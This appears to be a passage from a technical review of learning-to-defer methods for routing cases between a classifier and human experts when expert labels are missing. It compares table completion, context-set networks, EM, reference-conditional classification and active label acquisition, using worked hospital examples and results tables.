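Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, fill in the table for a single expert in three steps:

1. Train a network on all the images and their true classes, and keep the features it computes for each image.
2. Train a small model on those features to predict whether the expert is right about an image.
3. For each missing answer, enter the true class if the model predicts that the expert is right, and a random wrong class otherwise.

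Any deferral method that needs a full table can then use the result. The first step needs no expert labels. The second also uses images the expert never saw, through a technique such as FixMatch. If the model makes a confident prediction on a slightly altered copy of an image, FixMatch uses that prediction as the label for a strongly altered copy. The approach assumes that the expert's errors cluster on similar images.

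The researchers' simulated experts fit that assumption. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 groups, and the task was to name the group. One expert knew 60 of the classes and another knew 90. For images from other classes, both chose at random among all the classes, favouring similar classes. With 120 expert answers for 40,000 training images (0.3%), Mozannar and Sontag's method reached 99.0% of its full-table accuracy with the weaker expert and 98.8% with the stronger one. This is impressive for so few labels, but the measure is lenient. If the full table gave 90% accuracy, 99% of that would be a loss of 0.9 points, which is more than the difference in accuracy between many deferral losses.

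The researchers also scored the predictions of whether the expert was right, using F0.5, which penalises false "right" predictions most. For the stronger expert, the FixMatch version scored 92.4 with 40 answers, barely above the score of about 92 that predicting "right" every time would get for an expert with 90% accuracy. The results for the weaker expert are more informative. The FixMatch version's score rose from 79.7 with 40 answers to 84.1 with 120 and 87.0 with 5,000. A standard classifier trained on the same features, without the unlabelled images, started lower at 74.5 but reached 89.2 with 5,000 answers. Using the unlabelled images therefore helps most when answers are very scarce, and can lower the score when there are many.

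Hemmer and colleagues then used the answers of a real radiologist who had checked 2,350 chest X-rays for airspace opacity. A panel of three radiologists supplied the true classes. With 12 answers, Mozannar and Sontag's method reached 99.1% of the accuracy it had with the full table, and the system was more accurate than either the radiologist or the classifier alone. The researchers found no systematic increase in bias, but the differences in accuracy between age groups grew under all three deferral methods they tried, by 0.8 to 2.6 points on average.

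The experts labeled equal numbers of images from each class. The choice of images therefore depended on the true class, but this did little harm because both datasets were balanced. In a hospital where 5% of X-rays show disease, the experts' labels would need to be weighted to correct for this sampling.

With several experts, recording only "right" or "wrong" in the filled-in table causes another problem. On images that suggest a rare condition, the generalist is right 55% of the time and the radiologist 90%. Both figures are above one half, so a model that predicted these accuracies perfectly would mark both doctors as right on every such image. With fees of 0.10 and 0.25, the router would then choose the generalist, whose real expected cost is 0.55 compared with the radiologist's 0.35. Entering the predicted probability that each expert is right avoids this problem, and the additive loss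 can use those probabilities directly. A two-stage system could also skip the table and compare the predicted accuracies with the predictor's confidence.

### Experts who arrive later

Hemmer and colleagues' method needs a new model for each expert. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024) instead trains a deferral rule that can adapt to an expert absent from its training data. The rule takes as input the image and a small set of the new expert's past decisions, called a context set.

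Training such a rule normally takes many answers from many experts. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) reduces the number needed by filling in the table first. A single network, shared by all the experts, takes an expert's context set, which contains images, their true classes and the expert's answers. It compares a new image with these examples to predict whether the expert will be right. FixMatch again provides extra training on unlabelled images. The deferral rule is then trained on the completed table and uses the same network to process the context sets of new experts.

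They simulated ten experts on CIFAR-10, each always right on eight of the ten classes and always wrong on the other two. With 100 answers per expert, system accuracy was about 89%, compared with 76.3% for the classifier alone and 85.8% for a version that ignored which expert was available. On traffic signs, with 86 answers per expert, the system reached 92.9% and the classifier alone 74.8%. Half of the experts in the evaluation had not contributed to the table, and the researchers report that the results held for them too. Each of these new experts provided 50 answers during the evaluation. At the prices used earlier, 50 answers would cost the hospital €500 from a generalist and €2,000 from a radiologist, and the system would not need retraining.

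These experts are very easy to model, because one answer per class shows exactly what an expert knows. Ten answers would be enough to fill in that expert's column without error. The network that filled in the table was also far larger than the predictor, and a hospital that owned such a network would use it as its predictor. Ramgolam and colleagues deliberately kept the predictor small because a large one would solve CIFAR-10 almost perfectly and leave little reason to defer.

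The researchers also report two weaknesses in the method. First, when each expert knew only two classes, even the best version was 0.9 points less accurate than the classifier alone, and the version that ignored the expert's identity was 11.8 points less accurate. Second, each expert's starting answers must be either always right or always wrong on a given kind of image. A generalist who is right 85% of the time on similar X-rays does not meet that condition.

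### Treating missing answers as hidden variables

If the table is filled in beforehand, any mistakes carry over into the deferral system. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, estimate the missing answers during training instead. Their system has a router, a predictor and one model per expert that predicts the expert's answers. They train it with expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for data with hidden values that alternates between two steps. The E step uses the current models to estimate the missing answers and who should have handled each example. The M step retrains the models on those estimates and the answers that are present.

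Suppose the router gives the predictor, the generalist and the radiologist shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on an image that shows pneumonia. The predictor gives pneumonia a probability of 0.7. The generalist's answer is in the table and is wrong, so its probability is 0. The radiologist's answer is missing, but the radiologist's model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.9. Leaving aside an approximation in the method, the E step multiplies each share by the corresponding probability, which gives 0.14, 0 and 0.45. These are rescaled to 0.24, 0 and 0.76, and the M step trains the router towards them.

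The method assumes that the true class is the answer of whoever the router selected. The update formulas show that this can exaggerate an expert's skill. Suppose the radiologist's model gives a 60% chance of a correct answer, and the current estimate assigns the image entirely to the radiologist. Because the true class is then assumed to be the radiologist's answer, the E step treats that missing answer as almost certainly right. Retraining on such estimates raises the radiologist's apparent accuracy, and the router then selects the radiologist more often. Recorded answers limit this effect, so it should be worst for experts who have given few.

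Nguyen and colleagues tested the method by deleting expert answers at random. Their score is the average accuracy over all possible divisions of work between the predictor and the experts. Cells with three values list the scores, in order, for a simple method that lets the router choose only among available answers, for filling in missing answers with FixMatch, and for EM.

| Data | Full table | 30% missing | 70% missing |
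|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two simulated experts | 75.4 | 72.8, 67.4, 73.3 | 67.7, 66.5, 71.2 |
| Colon tissue, two pathologists | 89.5 | 87.5, 86.9, 90.5 | 87.1, 86.9, 88.4 |
| Mouse bone, eight annotators | 79.6 | 79.7, 81.9, 83.5 | 81.3, 82.6, 83.1 |

EM has the highest score in every comparison, but this is weaker evidence for EM than it seems. On CIFAR-100, the simulated experts made random errors on half of the groups, which violates the assumption behind filling in. The filling-in method in this test also appears to lack the network trained on true classes. In Hemmer and colleagues' X-ray test, versions with that network scored 39% higher on average than versions without it when there were fewer than 100 answers.

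On the mouse bone dataset, every method did better with missing answers than with the full table. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to annotators whose accuracy differed between the training and test images, so a router trained on the full table chose the wrong annotator. Whatever the reason, we can't use this dataset to measure how much missing answers reduce performance.

Of the settings, batch size (the number of examples that training processes at once) had the clearest effect. On colon tissue with 30% of expert labels missing, EM scored 87.6 with batches of 20 and 90.5 with batches of 100. With the smaller batches, it led the simple method by only 0.1 points. The results include no measure of variation between runs.

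The batch size matters because the method controls the experts' workload within each batch. Nguyen and colleagues cite a radiologist who misdiagnosed a patient on a day with 162 cases, when the average was 50. The hospital sets a minimum and maximum share of cases for each expert and for the predictor. After each E step, the method multiplies each expert's shares by a factor that brings their average over the batch within the limits. If the radiologist's factor is 0.5, shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 become 0.2, 0.3 and 0.25, which are then rescaled to 0.27, 0.40 and 0.33. The factor acts much like a fee, except that its size is set automatically during training.

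When the predictor handled about a quarter of the cases and three pathologists shared the rest, the unrestricted system sent 46% of all cases to the most accurate pathologist. Balancing the work reduced this share to 26%, and accuracy fell from 97.4% to 96.4%. The balance was not exact because the workload limits apply to the training data, and new cases may differ.

EM took 12.8 hours on a GPU for the eight mouse-bone annotators, while filling in the missing labels with FixMatch and then training took nearly 30 hours. Both methods need a model for every expert, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest grouping similar experts when there are hundreds.

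### Using an expert who has answered everything

If one expert has answered every example, those answers also contain information about the others. Montreuil and colleagues use this in reference-conditional classification. They call the fully observed expert the reference and learn three probabilities for each image:

- p, the probability that the reference is wrong
- a, the probability that the other expert is wrong when the reference is right
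- b, the probability that the other expert is wrong when the reference is wrong

The other expert's error rate is then (1 − p)a + pb. Every example helps estimate p, and only the estimates of a and b depend on the incomplete column. At deployment, the system does not know whether the reference would be right, but it needs only this combined error rate, to which it adds the fee.

Suppose the generalist has read all 1,000 images of some kind and is wrong on 15%. The radiologist has read a random 100 of them, is never wrong when the generalist is right, and is wrong on a third of the images the generalist gets wrong. The radiologist's estimated error rate is therefore 0.85 × 0 + 0.15 × 1/3 = 5%. Using the generalist as the reference lowers the variance of this estimate by 27% compared with a plain average of the radiologist's results. Without the reference, the radiologist would have to read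 37% more images to achieve the same precision.

In general, the variance falls by the share of it that the reference explains, multiplied by the share of answers that are missing. In a simulation by Montreuil and colleagues, with three quarters of the answers missing and a reference that explained 64% of the variance, the variance fell by 47.5%, close to the predicted 48%. With an unrelated reference there was no gain, and in the smallest sample with the fewest answers the variance was about 4% higher than for a plain average.

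In two-stage training, the fixed predictor could serve as the reference, since the hospital knows for free where it is right, but this may not help much. If the predictor is wrong on 30% of images, and the radiologist is wrong on 2% of the images the predictor gets right and 12% of those it gets wrong, the reduction is only 4%.

Montreuil and colleagues developed the method for systems that buy extra information for an expert. They always had each expert's answer without that information, so their experiments apply to missing expert labels only by analogy. They used two datasets, each with three experts and four sources of information. FEVER contains factual claims, for which the system could buy retrieved passages, and Sensitive contains card transactions, for which it could buy customer data. They compared buying all four sources for a few records with buying fewer sources for more records,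 keeping the number of purchases the same. The figures are average error plus fees over eight runs, so lower is better.

| Data | Purchases | Reference method, all sources on fewer records | Reference method, fewer sources on more records | Additive loss, all sources on fewer records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 1,404 | 0.685 | 0.674 | 0.651 |
| FEVER | 11,248 | 0.627 | 0.601 | 0.624 |
| FEVER | 45,000 | 0.574 | 0.571 | 0.587 |
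| Sensitive | 1,000 | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.285 |
| Sensitive | 8,000 | 0.263 | 0.256 | 0.270 |
| Sensitive | 32,000 | 0.252 | 0.252 | 0.259 |

Spreading the label purchases over more records helped most at medium budgets. With 11,248 purchases on FEVER and 8,000 on Sensitive, it gave better results in all eight runs. At the largest budget every record is complete, so the two versions of the reference method use the same data. The additive loss performed best at the two smallest FEVER budgets, perhaps because the reference method has more probabilities to estimate.

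The researchers tried no other loss on the incomplete records, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from the reference. Separate heads might have done equally well. The smallest budgets are also misleading, because the researchers used a complete validation table to choose when to stop training. On FEVER, that table contained 15,000 expert labels that the budget did not count, more than ten times the smallest training budget.

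### Choosing which answers to add

If the hospital can buy more answers, it should buy those most likely to change a decision. When the predictor and the expert are both right or both wrong about an image, who answers doesn't affect accuracy. Charusaie and colleagues designed an active learning method that first looks for the expert's error boundary, which separates the cases the expert gets right from the ones they get wrong. It then trains a predictor and a router to suit that boundary. Their analysis covers one expert and two classes.

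For example, suppose an expert reads every X-ray correctly above some level of contrast and none below it. The hospital can sort 10,000 images by contrast, ask the expert about the middle one, discard the half that the answer settles, and repeat. About 14 answers locate the boundary exactly, so the hospital can fill in the rest of the expert's column. With 14 answers on random images, the hospital still wouldn't know whether the expert reads about 13% of the images correctly.

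The difference grows as the target becomes stricter. When experts label random examples, Charusaie and colleagues' error bounds require a number of labels proportional to log(1/ε)/ε² to get within ε of the lowest error, in both joint and staged training. Halving ε therefore more than quadruples the number of labels, whereas halving the uncertain gap in the contrast example takes one more label.

Real experts rarely have such a sharp boundary. If each of the 14 answers has a 5% chance of being misleading, there is a 51% chance that at least one sends the search into the wrong half, and the search never returns to the half it discarded. A practical method has to repeat queries or keep doubtful candidates, as importance-weighted active learning does, and this may eliminate most of the saving in queries.

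Reference-conditional classification suggests a more robust way to choose which readings to buy. In the example with 1,000 images, the radiologist made errors only where the generalist was also wrong. If the hospital bought 90 of its 100 readings on images that the generalist misread, the standard error of the radiologist's error rate would fall from 1.9 to about 0.8 points. This choice depends on the true class, which would bias an ordinary head. It does not bias a or b, because each describes only one group of images and is unaffected by different query rates between the groups. This is a deduction, like the one for separate heads. Montreuil and colleagues' guarantee does not cover it, because the guarantee requires that purchases not depend on the current example's true class.

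### Matching the method to the table

The label counts below come from the tests described above, except those for separate heads, which are a rough judgement.

| Method | Answers per expert | Must experts answer the same examples? | When a new expert arrives | If the hospital can buy more answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate heads, available answers only | Hundreds or more | No | Collect answers and train one new head | Choose by image, or add weights if the true class affects the choice |
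| Filling in with predicted answers | About a dozen to a few hundred, if errors cluster | No | Train a new model of the expert | Random images, with weights if the classes are unbalanced |
| One network that reads context sets | About 20 to 100 from each of several consistent experts | No | Collect about 50 answers, with no retraining | Add experts who differ from those already included |
| Missing answers as hidden variables (EM) | 30% to 80% of the examples | No | Retrain the system with another expert model | Random images, as in the tests |
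| Reference-conditional classification | All examples for the reference, a fraction for the others | Yes, each must overlap with the reference | Collect answers and train two new heads | Favour images that the reference misread, if the other experts' errors fall there |
| Searching for the error boundary | Few, if the boundary is sharp | No | Repeat the search | Essential, since each answer determines the next query |
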